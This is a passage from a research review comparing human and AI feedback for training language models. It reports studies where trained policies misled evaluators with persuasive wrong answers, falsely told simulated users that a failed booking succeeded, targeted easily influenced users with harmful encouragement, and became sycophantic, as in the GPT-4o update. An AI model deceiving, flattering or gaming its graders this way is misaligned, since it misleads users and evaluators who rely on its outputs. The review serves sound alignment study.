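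The researchers then ran a blind comparison of accuracy, coverage and coherence on 70 examples and found no significant difference. With so few examples, a win rate would have to differ from 50 percent by about 12 points to be significant. The researchers report no human evaluations over the course of training, so the study doesn't show which policy would have deteriorated first.

For the harmlessness result, evaluators rated only whether each answer was harmless, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100 percent.

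### What newer comparisons measure

The 2026 review of RLHF by Liu and colleagues still cites Lee and colleagues on how close AI feedback can get to human feedback. Work since Lee and colleagues' paper mostly compares AI labels with human labels or has people check a single trained policy.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement rates for several ways of labeling preferences. Language models working alone reached 75 percent on objective tasks and 63 percent on the others. People working without language models reached 81 and 76 percent. The best method, in which people guided the models and the models were given similar examples to consult, reached 93 and 84 percent. Developers can therefore combine human and AI feedback instead of relying on only one. But these figures compare only the labels, so they don't show how policies trained on those labels would differ.

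*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had both LLM judges and people compare a policy before and after reinforcement learning. By majority vote, the judges preferred the trained policy on 63.3 percent of prompts and the original on 13.3 percent. The human figures were 50.7 and 8.7 percent. The judges chose the trained policy more often mainly because they declared fewer ties. Among comparisons with a winner, people chose it 85 percent of the time and the judges 83 percent. The test was small and the human annotators weren't experts, but the results give no sign that training had fooled the judges more than it fooled people.

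### Persuading people under time pressure

People also accept wrong answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained policies to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Training raised human approval in all three experiments but barely changed how often the policies were right:

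| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | Reward model fitted to human verdicts on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Two simple tests per problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

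The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The trained policy's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the policy had never seen those tests. In training, the researchers had used the two simplest existing tests for each problem as a stand-in for human judgment, because their evaluators tended to rely on simple tests.

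None of these policies received rewards directly from people during training, so a policy could fool the human evaluators only through behavior it had learned from an automatic reward.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) argues that flaws in the setup caused much of this effect. The code cut the stories so short that the policy lacked the information to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right.

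A repeat of the experiment with Chatbot Arena votes used a newer Llama model and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49 to 72 percent. When the story information was removed again but the other changes were kept, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or another change must therefore account for part of the difference.

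The original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain policies in the other two experiments. They found that the programming experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

The criticism doesn't change the finding that people accepted more of the policy's wrong outputs after it was trained, but it does weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such outputs. A policy that can't find the right answer can gain reward only by being persuasive, and policies trained against LLM judges also exploited those judges mainly on problems they couldn't solve.

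### Feedback from users

Developers can also train a model on feedback from its users, who have less time and training than paid evaluators and may want something other than an accurate answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied this with simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the users could not see the error and gave worse feedback if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

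In simulated therapy conversations, the researchers made some users easy to influence and had them reward the policy for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the policy learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. As with the questions about former capitals, a small share of divergent episodes was enough because the policy could recognize them. Using LLM judges to filter out harmful conversations reduced the problem in some settings, but in others the policy learned subtler manipulation.

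In most of these experiments, the simulated users were Llama 3 8B Instruct, the same model that the policy started from. The feedback therefore came from an AI closely related to the policy, so the study is not direct evidence about human feedback. Williams and colleagues argue that at least a small minority of real users would reward the same behavior, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

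On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

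The tests before release had the same problem as AlpacaFarm's flat curve. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged it partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a preference for agreement could raise both the training reward and the test result. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it.

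The company changed several things at once and doesn't report an experiment that removed only the user ratings, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem. An LLM judge might not have prevented it, because in the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges chose sycophantic answers more often than people did.

### Noise, cost and consistency

AI labels are much cheaper than human labels. Dubois and colleagues paid about $3,000 for human preferences on 10,000 pairs, or $300 per thousand, while their simulated annotators cost $6 per thousand. For the same money, a developer could buy about 50 times as many AI labels, which would reduce random error by a factor of about seven but wouldn't reduce bias. Human feedback is therefore at a greater disadvantage when labels are scarce. When a developer can afford enough labels, the biases that labelers share matter more.

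Some researchers try to combine AI and human feedback. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a set of human labels to correct the bias in AI labels. Because this method treats human preference as the target, it can correct an AI judge where it differs from people, but it can't remove biases that people share, such as a preference for flattery.

AI labelers are also more consistent with one another than people are. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other on nearly 80 percent of 300 comparisons, while LLM annotators agreed on more than 90 percent. Consistent labels give a clearer training signal when they are correct, but if the labelers share an error, a policy that learns to exploit it can earn the reward every time. Variation among people gives some protection, because a trick that works on one rater may fail on another. A reward model fitted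 to many people's labels loses some of this protection, because it gives each response one fixed score that reflects the preferences they share.

### Access to the grader

The policy has the same access to its grader in standard RLHF as in the version of RLAIF that fits a reward model. In both, it can test thousands of variations against the reward model but none against the people or language model that labeled the data.

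When an LLM judge grades the policy directly, the policy can learn to exploit the judge's own mistakes at every training step. Paid human evaluators would be too expensive to use this often, though a company with many users can collect ratings on a similar scale. One advantage of direct grading is that a general-purpose judge, unlike a reward model, wasn't fitted to the starting policy's answers. When Lee and colleagues used the same small labeler both to grade directly and to train a reward model, people preferred the directly graded policy's summaries 60 percent of the time.

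Graders also differ in how much evidence they can examine. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes for a story of about 5,000 tokens, and the users in the booking experiment could not see that the tool had failed. An LLM judge could read the whole story and the tool's error message in seconds. On tasks like these, AI feedback might produce fewer divergent episodes even if the judge shares some of the policy's weaknesses.

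### Judges and models' descriptions of themselves

AI judges may also share an idea of good behavior with other models but not with people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behavior. The models also answered ordinary prompts, and 151 people and three LLM judges rated the answers. No judge rated models from its own developer.

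On "responsiveness", which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Adjusting for answer length and formatting didn't remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. Allowing for noise in the human ratings and the questionnaire raises the human figure only to 0.26. If models and judges share an idea of what a responsive assistant is like, a policy could score well with an AI judge by matching that idea without scoring as well with people.

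However, the evidence is weak. The difference appeared on only one of five traits, with a p-value of 0.04 and no correction for testing several traits. Contreras calls it suggestive. The study also did not train any policies.

Another of its results is weaker than it looks. The judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. But the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, so even a perfect measure of the verbosity people perceived would correlate with them at about 0.56 (√0.31). Adjusting for this raises the human correlation to about 0.79, which means much of the gap may be due to noise in the human ratings.

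### Human labels and related reward models

A reward model trained on human labels can still share an origin with the policy it grades, because developers build reward models from pretrained language models. Dubois and colleagues started their reward models, including those trained on human labels, from the same fine-tuned LLaMA model as the policy. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model for the policy and for the reward models trained on human and AI labels.

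A base model can substantially influence a reward model's preferences. Christian and colleagues report that the choice between Gemma and Llama as the base accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in how ten leading reward models differed in their rankings of single-token answers. When they compared language models from the two families directly, the difference in preference between "Freedom" and "Love" tended to grow with model size. Training on enough human labels can remove some of these inherited preferences, but labels from a related model might reinforce them.

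The two direct comparisons don't show that AI feedback works much worse when the labeler and the policy share an origin. In AlpacaFarm, the AI labeler and the policy came from different developers, and people preferred the policy trained on human labels. In Lee and colleagues' study, the labeler and the policy came from the same family, and AI feedback did as well as human feedback or better. A large penalty for shared origin would produce the opposite pattern, but the studies used different tasks, models and human labels, and neither trained the same policy on labels from both a related and an unrelated model.
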